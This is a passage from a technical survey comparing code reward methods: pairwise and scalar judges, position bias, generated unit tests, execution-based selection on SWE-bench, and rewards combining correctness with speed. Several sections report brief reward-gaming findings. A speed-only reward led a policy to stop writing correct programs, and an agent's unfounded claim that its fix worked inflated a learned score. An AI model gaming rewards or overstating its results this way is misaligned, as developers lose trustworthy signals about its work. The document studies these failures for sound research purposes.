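|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 7.3 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 11.4 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 7.6 | 46.9 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 9.7 | 51.6 | 64.5 | 71.2 |

For QwQ-32B, pairwise judging beats pointwise scoring by 31 points if ties count as failures and by 7.5 points if they count as half. Ties therefore explain most, but not all, of the apparent weakness of pointwise scoring. The remaining lead of 3.5 to 11 points is probably an overestimate, because a finer scale would rank some of the tied pairs better than chance.

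Judging programs in pairs still works better than judging them singly after the judge is trained. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and judge them at the same time. One version judged pairs and another judged single programs. On LiveCodeBench v5, the pairwise version's choices were correct 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the other version. The pairwise version also led by about 7 points on two other benchmarks.

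However, the training reward may have kept the pointwise marks coarse. After marks were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the judge was rewarded only if its mark was within 0.2 of the truth, which was 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Without this rule, the judge learned to give every program a safe mark of 0.5. But the rule also pushes marks toward the two ends of the scale, where ties are common.

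### Pairwise judges against trained scalar models

CodeJudgeBench also tests two trained scalar models, both AceCodeRM models from the AceCoder project, on the same pairs as the pairwise judges. In the repair task, the judge also gets a faulty program with its error message and must choose between two attempts to fix it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in both tasks.

| Judge | Method | Code generation (%) | Code repair (%) |
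|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | Scalar | 54.0 | 45.6 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Scalar | 57.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Pairwise, brief reasoning | 58.9 | 61.3 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Pairwise, brief reasoning | 59.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pairwise, long reasoning | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Pairwise, long reasoning | 76.9 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pairwise, long reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 |

On code generation, comparison by itself seems to make little difference. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is given both programs, scores about one point higher than AceCodeRM-32B, a scalar model of the same size. The large gains appear in models trained to reason at length before they answer. QwQ-32B reaches 69.4% even when it scores each program separately, if ties count as half, which is 12 points above AceCodeRM-32B. Comparing the programs adds another 7.5 points. A scalar model computes its score in a single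 pass, so it cannot first work through a program step by step.

The repair results say less about the two methods, because AceCodeRM learned from complete solutions to problems and not from repairs.

AceCodeRM is also a weak representative of scalar models. It never trained on near misses, and CodeJudgeBench contains many of them because strong models wrote its programs. The most useful missing comparison would be to run the stronger CodeScaler and Themis-RM models on this benchmark, which would take only two passes per pair.

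The results also vary when the standard is what developers prefer. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar et al., 2026) tested 13 judges on choices that developers had made between two code completions, two edits or two chat answers. Each pairwise judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the study seems to have counted a pair as a failure if the verdict changed. On completions, GRM-Gemma-2B, a general-purpose scalar model with 2 billion parameters, scored 60.8%, ahead of the best pairwise judge, Claude Sonnet 4, at 55.6%. But if a changed verdict counts as half a success, Claude Sonnet 4 rises to about 65%. The scalar model also scored only 45.8% on edits, which is worse than guessing, and 53.4% on chat answers.

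### Verdicts that depend on the order

A scalar model scores each program separately, so the order of the programs can't affect the result, but it often affects a pairwise judge's choice. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy changed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct program came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer the second program in all three of the benchmark's tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct program came first in code generation and when it came second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias.

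Mittal and colleagues compared a judge's accuracy on all pairs with its accuracy on only the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. The two differed by 10 to 45 points for models trained as judges. For general-purpose models, the paper's text gives a range of 8 to 24 points, but its results for Llama-3.1-70B on chat answers show a difference of 39.

Other studies also found that the order of the answers affects the result. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that a Qwen judge was more accurate when the correct answer came second, even with no misleading material in the prompt. For code translation, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that the two best methods reached only about 65% accuracy in pairwise comparison, and that reversing the order often changed the result.

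A changed verdict is at least a useful warning that the first one may be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' first verdicts agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, and on 47% to 51% of those where it changed. The latter is no better than guessing, so it makes sense to treat such pairs as ties. The study also trained a simple classifier to predict a change from the judge's internal state during the first reading, which could let a developer ask again only about doubtful pairs. The pairs came from JudgeBench, which covers more than code.

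Order effects do more harm when a judge selects among several programs than when it compares two. Jiang and colleagues tested this with five programs per problem, counting a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Qwen3-14B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B are almost equally accurate on single pairs (72.4% and 72.9%), but their success rates in the stricter test were 37.2% and 29.9% on programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's stronger preference for one position.

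### Verdicts that form a circle

A judge's verdicts can be intransitive, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Conflicting criteria can produce such a cycle, as in the earlier example with time, memory and maintainability. A judge asked to consider only correctness can also produce one, for example if it always prefers the second program it sees. If the prompts show A then B, B then C, and C then A, it picks B, C and A. A knockout between the three programs would not reveal the cycle, because it leaves out the third comparison.

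Random mistakes can also produce cycles. If the programs have a true order and the judge gets each pair wrong 10% of the time, a set of three programs produces a cycle 9% of the time. If the judge can't distinguish the programs and guesses, the rate is 25%. These rates are calculated from simple assumptions, not measured on code judges. Scalar scores can't form a cycle, but the order they give can still be wrong.

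### What comparisons cost

The difference in compute is larger than the difference in the number of calls. Suppose a problem is 500 tokens long, each program is 300, and the judge writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each verdict.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar scores | 16 | 12,800 | 0 |
| Swiss rounds, 48 comparisons | 48 | 52,800 | 96,000 |
| Round robin | 120 | 132,000 | 240,000 |

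Asking about every pair in both orders would double the numbers in the last two rows. Language models take much longer to write tokens than to read them, so the gap in time is even larger. The extra time may be acceptable for one difficult problem, but it would make a training run that scores hundreds of thousands of programs far slower.

A developer could use both methods by scoring all 16 programs with a scalar model and comparing only the four with the highest scores. Comparing all six pairs in both orders takes 12 comparisons. This can only find a correct program if the scalar model places at least one in the top four.

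### Learning to mark from pairs

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs only in training. Its generative reward model writes criteria for the task and then scores one response at a time, so it needs 16 calls for 16 candidates. Training such a model normally requires human scores, but PaTaRM needs only labels showing which of two responses is better.

During training, the model judges each response in a pair several times, giving a score each time. A judgment of the better response earns a reward if its score is above the worse response's average, and a judgment of the worse response earns one if its score is below the better response's average. Suppose the better response gets 8, 7 and 6, averaging 7, and the worse one gets 7, 6 and 5, averaging 6. Only the 8 and 7 for the better response and the 6 and 5 for the worse one earn rewards.

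The team also trained Bradley-Terry scalar models on the same data, starting from the same Qwen3 models. RM-Bench works like RewardBench but also varies the style of the responses.

| Model | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RM-Bench, hard part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reward training | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Scalar, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Scalar, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
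| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

The scalar models do better on RewardBench and much worse on RM-Bench, where the 8-billion-parameter version scores slightly below the model it started from. Style may be less likely to mislead models that write out their judgments. In best-of-8 selection among GPT-4o-mini's responses to general instructions, the two 8-billion-parameter models performed nearly equally, and both had a win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval. Among responses from the weaker Qwen3-4B, PaTaRM had a win rate of 20.0%, compared with 14.7% for the scalar model.

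These benchmarks either mix code with chat, mathematics and safety or contain mainly general instructions, so the advantage may not carry over to choosing programs. The results still show that a model trained on pairs can usefully score programs one at a time.

### Scores fitted to agents' attempts

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to train software agents. An agent searches a project's files, edits them and runs commands until it produces a patch. It makes eight attempts at each task, and tests check whether each patch works. If all eight fail, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them, even if one came close.

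Behavioral Self-Rewarding has the policy compare pairs of its own attempts, but only when both had the same test result. If both failed, the policy judges which one made more progress toward the real bug. It picks a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong, which is scored as 1, 2 or 3. The two attempts are presented in random order.

If all eight attempts fail, five Swiss rounds of four comparisons give 20 verdicts instead of the 28 in a round robin. The saving depends on the size of the group, and for six attempts the schedule still includes all 15 pairs. The method then fits a score s to each attempt by minimizing a weighted Bradley-Terry loss:

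```
loss = - sum of strength × ln sigmoid(s(winner) - s(loser))
       + (λ / 2) × sum of s^2
```

The second term keeps the scores finite.

The method rescales the scores within the group, ignores small differences from the average, and turns the remaining differences into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15. Three failed attempts with fitted scores of 0.8, 0 and −0.8 would get 0.15, 0 and −0.15. A successful attempt gets 1, so its reward is always higher than a failed attempt's.

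The table shows average success rates in three evaluation runs. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live Lite both consist of real software issues.

| Model and training steps | Benchmark | Tests only (%) | With comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | SWE-bench Verified | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | SWE-bench Verified | 32.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4 | 35.5 |
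| Qwen3-14B, 270 | SWE-bench-Live Lite | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | SWE-bench-Live Lite | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | SWE-bench-Live Lite | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The gains are small but appear in every row. Wu and colleagues also found gains of 0.8 to 1.5 points on a third benchmark, which tests command-line tasks. Random rewards of the same size didn't help; the model trained with them scored 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparisons added about 20% to the smaller model's training time, but extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because 270 steps with comparisons worked better than 400 steps without them. The reported standard deviations, up to 1.7 points, measure variation between repeated evaluations, not between training runs.

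The judge gets a correct reference patch for each training task, which pairwise judges usually don't have. The policy doesn't get that patch while it works. Some of the gain may therefore come from the patch rather than the comparisons, and the random-reward test can't separate the two. The team also tried scoring each attempt separately against a list of criteria and saw no clear improvement, but they abandoned that version without tuning it.

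The policy's verdicts agreed only moderately with those of an outside judge, Kimi K2.5. The macro F1 score was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing between two equally common answers gives about 0.5. Late in training, agreement fell somewhat while the policy's success rate kept rising.

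## When is it better to run the program than to predict its score?

Running the program is better when trustworthy tests exist or when the goal is to measure its speed or memory use. A learned score takes much less time and still works without reliable tests or a way to run the code. In 2025 experiments on repairing existing software, combining the two gave better results than either one alone, both for choosing among repairs and for training.

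### What a run tells, and what it needs

Zhu and colleagues give an example of a CodeScaler mistake that a single run would have exposed. In the problem, a string represents a row of balls, with 1 for black and 0 for white. The program must return the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that moves all the black balls to the right. CodeScaler gave a correct program a score of 3.97 and an incorrect one 7.53. The incorrect program counts the swaps for moving the black balls to the left, so for the string 100 it returns 0 instead of 2.

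This mistake is part of a pattern. Zhu and colleagues collected 347 groups in which CodeScaler gave the highest score to a wrong program although the group also contained a correct one. These wrong programs were 28% longer than correct top-scoring programs and contained 37% more keywords typical of algorithms, but length and vocabulary don't affect the result of running a program. In the example with the balls, the correct program has 278 characters and the incorrect one has 661.

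However, running a program gives evidence only about the input used. Both programs return 1 for the string 101, so a test with that string would not distinguish them.

A run also needs a sandbox, the right versions of any packages the program uses, and an input. To recognize a wrong answer, the developer needs the right answer too. Without it, a run reveals only crashes and programs that never finish.

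When the correct output isn't known, agreement among the candidate programs can partly substitute for it. MBR-Exec runs all the programs on the same inputs and picks the one whose outputs agree best with the others. This helps only if correct programs agree with each other more than wrong ones do. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, tested MBR-Exec on programs written by Llama3-8B. On HumanEval Plus, its picks were correct 60.3% of the time, compared with 53.6% for random picks. On LiveCodeBench, where only 12% of the programs were correct, it made almost no difference.

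### Choosing by generated tests

A language model can also write the expected results. The work by Ma and colleagues introduced CodeRM-8B, a small model trained for this purpose, and chooses a program in three steps:

1. The policy writes N programs for the problem.
2. The test writer produces M unit tests. Each one contains several inputs with expected results, and a program passes only if it gets all of them right.
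3. A sandbox runs every program on every unit test, and the program that passes the most tests wins.

Before training CodeRM-8B, its developers used general-purpose models to check whether running more tests helps select a correct program. For each HumanEval Plus problem, one model wrote 200 programs and another wrote 100 unit tests. With GPT-4o writing the tests, going from one test to 100 raised success by about 11 points for Llama3-8B's programs and 5 points for Llama3-70B's. But extra computation lowered success when Llama3-70B wrote the programs and Llama3.1-70B wrote the tests. The developers suspect that a large pool of programs can include incorrect ones that the tests fail to catch.

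The benefit was largest on hard problems. The team excluded problems that no program solved, then sorted the rest into five groups by the share of programs that were correct. Almost any choice succeeds on the easiest problems because most programs work, but the hardest problems have a few correct programs among many wrong ones, and a handful of tests leaves many of them tied.

To train CodeRM-8B, Ma and colleagues had Llama3.1-70B write tests for problems with known solutions. They ran each test on the solution and had the model repair the tests that failed. They also discarded tests that let through wrong programs from a weaker model. In best-of-N selection on HumanEval Plus, training without this last filter raised success from 66.7% to 69.7%, and training with it raised success to 71.1%.

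The table compares picking a program at random with two methods of choosing one. ArmoRM, the general-purpose reward model with separate heads for several criteria, scores each program without running it.

| Benchmark | Policy | Random pick | ArmoRM | CodeRM-8B's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Plus | Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 62.2 | 72.0 |
| HumanEval Plus | GPT-4o-mini | 83.0 | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| MBPP Plus | Llama3-8B | 49.2 | 48.4 | 66.7 |
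| MBPP Plus | GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 69.0 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama3-8B | 12.0 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini | 34.8 | 36.3 | 39.2 |

The tests outperform ArmoRM in every row, but ArmoRM is a weak baseline. It wasn't trained specifically to judge code, and on MBPP Plus it does worse than random selection. The policies date from 2024, and the gains were already much smaller for the stronger one on the two easier benchmarks.

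Because extra tests help most on hard problems, Ma and colleagues also varied the number of tests per problem. A small classifier uses the policy's hidden state to predict s, the share of its programs for a problem that will be correct. The method values b tests for that problem at 1 − (1 − s)^b and gives each new test to the problem where this value rises most. For example, if ten tests are available for two problems with s at 0.5 and 0.1, the easier problem gets four and the harder one gets six.

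This added at most about half a point on MBPP Plus. The small gain may be due to the formula, which gives the chance that at least one of b programs is correct rather than the value of b tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method, which other researchers designed for allocating programs, may not suit tests.

### When the tests and the program share a mistake

CodeRM-8B's tests are often wrong. On HumanEval Plus, a single unit test rejected a correct program 38.6% of the time. Voting still works because many wrong tests reject every program, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Wrong tests can distort the ranking when incorrect programs pass them.

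In the exercise with the two numbers, the problem asks for entries from different positions. Suppose the test writer misreads this as entries with different values, at least some of the time, and writes ten tests:

| Tests | Expected result | Fast program passes | Buggy program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with no pair of duplicates as the answer | Right | 7 | 7 |
| 1 with a pair of duplicates as the answer | Right | 1 | 0 |
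| 2 with a pair of duplicates as the answer | Wrong ("nothing") | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 8 | 9 |

The buggy program passes nine of the ten tests and the correct program passes eight, even though eight of the tests are right. Only three tests give different results for the two programs, and two of those are wrong.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* states the general condition. Its method, CURE, also picks the program that passes the most generated tests. On average, a correct program's lead over an incorrect one is:

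```
lead per test = p × (1 - a) - (1 - p) × b

p = share of tests with the right expected result
a = chance that the incorrect program passes a right test
b = chance that the incorrect program passes a wrong test
```

In the example, p is 0.8, a is 7/8 and b is 1, so the correct program's lead is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, meaning it trails by one test in ten. As the number of independent tests grows, the correct program becomes almost certain to finish ahead if its lead is positive, but the wrong choice becomes more certain if the lead is negative.

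Suppose 60% of tests are right, and the incorrect program passes 70% of the right tests and 10% of the wrong ones. The correct program's expected lead in pass rate is then 0.14. With eight tests, it scores higher 68% of the time and ties 24% of the time. With 100 tests, it scores higher more than 99% of the time. If the incorrect program instead reflects the test writer's misunderstanding and passes half of the wrong tests, the expected lead falls to −0.02. The correct program then scores higher about 34% of the time with 100 tests and about 15% with 1,000.

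CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests, and it rewards tests that separate correct programs from incorrect ones. If every correct program passes a test, the reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass. Suppose there are three correct programs and five incorrect ones. If all three correct programs pass a test and four incorrect ones fail it, the reward is 4. If one correct program fails and two incorrect ones pass, the reward is −2. The method doesn't need reference solutions, but it needs ground-truth tests during training to identify the correct programs.

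The reward directly penalizes shared mistakes on the training problems. On a new problem, the same model interprets the task twice, once for the program and once for the tests, so the same misreading can still affect both. CodeRM-8B, by contrast, receives a candidate program along with the problem, so it can copy a faulty program's output into the expected results in its tests.

### Generated tests against a learned score

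Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with tests written by ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, a model trained with CURE. For each problem in LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces, the model wrote eight programs and, for the test method, eight tests. Zhu and colleagues describe the two methods' success as comparable. On LiveCodeBench the tests reached 43.63%, while CodeScaler reached 41.29% when choosing among eight programs in another comparison in the same paper. The tests may therefore have a small advantage there, if the settings were the same.

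The difference in time is clearer. For N programs and M tests, the two costs are:

```
generated tests: N × (time to write a program)
                 + M × (time to write a test)
                 + N × M × (time to run a program on a test)

learned score:   N × (time to write a program)
                 + N × (time to score a program)
```

For 467 CodeForces problems on one A100 processor, writing the tests took 979.3 seconds and running them took 516.7, a total of 3.20 seconds per problem. Scoring with CodeScaler took 146.1 seconds, or 0.31 per problem. These times exclude writing the programs, which takes equally long with both methods.

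The tenfold advantage depends on the setting. The first row of this table is measured, and the other rows are calculated from it, assuming that each part of the cost grows in proportion to the number of programs or tests.

| Setting | Tests (seconds per problem) | Learned score (seconds per problem) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 programs, 8 generated tests | 3.20 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 8 programs, 8 existing tests | 1.11 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
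| 64 programs, 8 generated tests | 10.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 8 programs, 100 generated tests | 40 | 0.31 | 128 |

The advantage of predicting the score shrinks if the tests already exist or if many programs share them. It grows with the number of tests, which is a drawback for a method that needs many tests on hard problems. Running the tests in parallel would reduce the waiting time but not the total computation.

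The difference in speed may matter little if the programs take a long time to write. If the policy reasons at length and takes 20 seconds to write its eight programs, the total is 23.2 seconds when the programs are run and 20.3 seconds with the learned score, a saving of only about 12%.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester* argues that tests are more efficient than reward models because all candidates can share the same tests, whereas reward models have "quadratic complexity". This is true of reward models that compare every pair of programs, but a scalar model scores each program separately, so the number of scores grows only linearly.

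### Measuring speed

The case for running the programs is stronger when comparing their speed. A developer who can run both programs can time them, whereas even the best reward model on the Themis benchmark misjudges speed in about one pair in seven.

Timing a program also introduces errors, because other processes compete for the machine and the processor changes its clock speed. Suppose two programs take 100 and 105 milliseconds on average, and each measurement varies with a standard deviation of 10. One run of each puts them in the right order only 64% of the time. Averaging 25 independent runs of each raises this to 96%. Repetition doesn't help if the machine was busier during all the runs of one program, so alternating between the two is safer.

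Counting processor instructions avoids most of this variation. But an instruction that waits for data from main memory can take far longer than a simple addition, even though each counts as one. Time spent waiting for a disk or a network barely affects the count. Instruction counts are therefore good for comparing similar programs that mainly calculate, and less reliable for programs that move a lot of data.

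When timing a program, the choice of input often matters more than which clock is used. With ten numbers and no matching pair, the slow program from the exercise performs 45 additions and the fast one 10 look-ups, and the time to start Python hides the difference. Comparing two list sizes shows how the work grows. When the list doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 numbers, the slow program goes from 499,500 additions to 1,999,000, about four times as many, while the fast program's work only doubles. The input must also keep the program from finishing early. If the first two numbers add up to the target, the slow program stops after one addition, however long the list is.

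A program's running time is useful only if the program is correct. A program that always returns "nothing" is faster than any real solution, and it gives the right answer when no pair in the list adds up to the target. A developer therefore needs to check the output on large inputs as well as small ones, preferably inputs whose answer is known in advance. For example, a list of 10,000 even numbers has no pair that adds up to an odd target. Replacing the last two entries with an odd number and the even number that adds up to the target with it gives a list of the same length with one known answer, which the program that always returns "nothing" gets wrong.

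### What running can't settle

If a developer renames every variable in a program to a meaningless letter, the program still gives the same output for every input, so no test of its behavior can detect the change. The next person to edit the code will notice it, though. Assessing readability therefore requires a reader, a static checker or a learned score.

Security faults often affect a program's behavior only on inputs that an ordinary tester wouldn't try, such as a command typed into a program that uses `eval`. Even if the tests include some attacks, a program that passes them may still be vulnerable to others.

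Some code is also hard to run in isolation. It may need a private database, special hardware or old versions of many packages. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents 8,135 tasks from real Python projects in which an agent's changes can be run and tested. The researchers had to search partly by hand for package versions that worked together. They also list an earlier collection, SWE-Gym, in which only 2,438 tasks have an environment for running the code and 66,894 do not. A reward model can score code for any of these tasks, but no tests can confirm its scores where there is no environment.

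### Combining tests with a learned score

Jain and colleagues tested a combination of running programs and predicting their scores in April 2025. Their agent, based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, made 26 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt succeeded 34.4% of the time, and at least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4% of the issues.

For the tests, they trained a second agent to explore the project and write new tests for the reported bug. They also ran the project's existing tests to check whether a patch had broken anything else. For the learned score, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of the two answers, so it lies between 0 and 1.

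The combined method first shortlists the patches with the highest learned scores. Among these, it favors the ones that pass the most existing tests, then adds the number of new tests passed to the learned score, so the learned score only breaks ties within the shortlist. For example, a patch that passes eight new tests and has a learned score of 0.9 gets 8.9, which beats a patch with eight tests and 0.3 (8.3) and one with seven tests and 0.95 (7.95).

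| Method of choosing among 26 patches | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 43.7 |
| Learned score alone | 42.8 |
| Learned score and existing tests | 47.4 |
| Learned score, existing tests and new tests, without the shortlist | 49.8 |
| The full method | 51.0 |

The combination resolves 7.3 points more than tests alone and 8.2 more than the learned score alone. It works because the two methods make different mistakes. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests separated the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, so tests alone left many ties. For a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The shortlist probably helps by removing some of the incorrect patches that these tests would favor.

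Confident language from the agent can inflate the learned score. In one failed attempt, the agent wrote that its fix worked, and the model attended most to that passage and answered "yes". Jain and colleagues conclude that the agent's stated thoughts strongly influence the score. But removing only the thoughts lowered success from 42.8% to 41.4%, while removing everything except the final patch lowered it to 37.6%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from removing the agent's commands and their results. Those results include the output of programs the agent ran, so this "execution-free" score depends partly on execution.

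A stronger learned score changes the comparison. For *SWE-RM* (December 2025), Shum, Hui and colleagues trained a larger reward model on about 100,000 attempts labeled by tests. They reported results for choosing among 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. The other two methods came from DeepSWE, an earlier project.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Coder-Max (%) |
|---|---|---|
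| Single attempt | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| DeepSWE's generated tests | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| DeepSWE's learned score | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM's learned score | 62.0 | 74.6 |

SWE-RM beats the generated tests by 7 points or more with both policies, partly because it can process a whole attempt of up to 256,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues limited the input to 32,000 tokens, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of the attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, and success fell from 74.4% to 67.4%. They didn't report results for selecting attempts with SWE-RM and tests together, so it is unclear whether tests would still add as much as they did in R2E-Gym.

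All of these results depend on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with known faults. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark rated it "Flawed" in September 2026. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the issues in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 issues it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit chose issues that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 issues have such tests. Comparisons between methods on the same patches are more trustworthy than the success rates.

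Shum and colleagues combined test outcomes with the learned score in training, and also evaluated the result on other benchmarks. An attempt that passes the tests earns 1 plus its learned score, a failed attempt earns only the learned score, and an unfinished one earns the learned score minus 0.5. Since the learned score lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can't earn more than a successful one, but the policy can still learn from differences in the learned score between failed attempts.

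| Benchmark | Tests only (%) | Learned score only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-Live Lite | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3 | 33.0 | 35.7 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 30.0 | 31.3 | 32.5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, training with a reward that combined tests and the learned score reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone, a difference of 15 issues. A gain this small wouldn't be convincing on one benchmark, but the combined reward did better on all five. With the learned score alone, the model improved faster early in training but had weaker results later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors that no test corrected.

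Here too, a reward model's skill at choosing among candidates poorly predicted the results of training with it. Shum and colleagues also trained a policy with another reward model that was about as good at choosing patches, but its scores were poorly calibrated and it was worse at separating correct attempts from incorrect ones. That policy reached only 12.0% on SWE-bench-Live Lite and 15.0% on Terminal Bench.

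## How should correctness and speed be combined into one training reward?

Reinforcement learning usually needs one reward per program, even when a developer measures both correctness and speed. The best-supported way to combine them is to give credit for speed only if the program is correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on the same problems. Those that followed this rule produced much faster programs, mostly with little loss of correctness. Adding a speed score to a correctness score lowered the smallest model's correctness by about 10 points. The evidence is less clear on how much reward a correct but slow program should get.

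### Four programs under each reward

In the exercise with the two numbers, the fast and slow programs are both correct, and the buggy one is fast but wrong. Suppose a fourth program tries every pair except pairs of equal numbers, so it is both wrong and slow. Let correctness be 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The speed score is 0.9 for the two quick programs and 0.2 for the two slow ones, and a program is fast enough if its speed score is at least 0.7.

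```
weighted sum = (1 - w) × correctness + w × speed
product      = correctness × speed

two-gate     = -1             if the program is wrong
               speed score    if it is correct (continuous version)
               0 or 1         if it is correct (binary version:
                              0 if too slow, 1 if fast enough)

collapsed    =  1             if it is correct and fast enough
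               -1             otherwise
```

The names "two-gate" and "collapsed" come from Chambon and colleagues. They also tried separate training streams, which they call multitask training, where each advantage comes from either the correctness reward or the speed reward, not both.

| Reward | Correct, fast | Correct, slow | Wrong, fast | Wrong, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
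| Weighted sum, w = 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Product | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-gate, continuous | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1 | −1 |
| Two-gate, binary | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Collapsed | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Separate streams: correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate streams: speed | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

With a weighted sum, the buggy program earns more than the slow one once w is above about 0.59. Even with a smaller w, the fast wrong program earns more than the slow wrong one, so a policy that can't yet solve the problem learns to write fast wrong programs. The speed stream also rewards wrong programs for being fast, and it gives the buggy program as much as the correct one.

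The product avoids this only if correctness is scored as all or nothing. If a developer uses the pass rate instead, the buggy program gets 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.68 and the slow one gets 0.20. The product also leaves almost no gap between a very slow correct program and a wrong one, while under the two-gate reward that gap is always at least 1.

The collapsed reward gives the slow program the same −1 as a failure, while the binary two-gate reward puts it halfway between failure and success.

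### What happened in training

Chambon and colleagues started from DeepMind's Code Contests collection. Its original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, too short to distinguish fast programs from slow ones, so they generated tests with much larger inputs. They kept 1,302 problems on which human solutions differed enough in running time, 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation. They ran the programs on an isolated service because timings on the training machines were too noisy.

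The policy writes one program from the problem statement, without seeing an existing solution or any timing results. In the experiments below, the team ranked each program's running time against those of human solutions on every large test. A program counted as fast enough if its average rank was in the fastest 30%. The team trained each policy for 10,000 steps with a version of GRPO.

The table shows the percentage of programs that were correct, and the percentage that were correct and ranked in the fastest half or fastest 30% of human solutions. Qwen is a 7-billion-parameter model, and CWM is a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. A dash means the comparison has no result for that model.

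| Training reward | Qwen: correct | Qwen: fastest half | Qwen: fastest 30% | CWM: correct | CWM: fastest half | CWM: fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only, including the new ones | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 71.5 | 35.6 | 17.1 |
| Collapsed | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 70.2 | 50.4 | 30.9 |
| Two-gate, binary | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 29.1 |
| Two-gate, continuous | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 | – | – | – |
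| Weighted sum, binary | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 68.3 | 49.9 | 31.0 |
| Separate streams, binary | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 | – | – | – |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | – |

When speed was the only reward, Qwen stopped writing correct programs altogether. Separate streams prevented that, but correctness was still 16 points lower than with the collapsed reward.

Qwen produced far fewer correct programs when trained with the weighted sum, but the correct ones were fast. About 71% of them ranked in the fastest half, compared with 68% for the collapsed reward and 44% for tests only.

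For CWM, the weighted sum did almost as well as the collapsed reward, with 1.9 points less correctness and about the same speed. This is probably because CWM solves most of the problems. In a group of mostly correct programs, the speed score mainly separates faster correct programs from slower ones. Qwen fails more than half the time, so in many more of its groups the speed score only separates wrong programs from each other.

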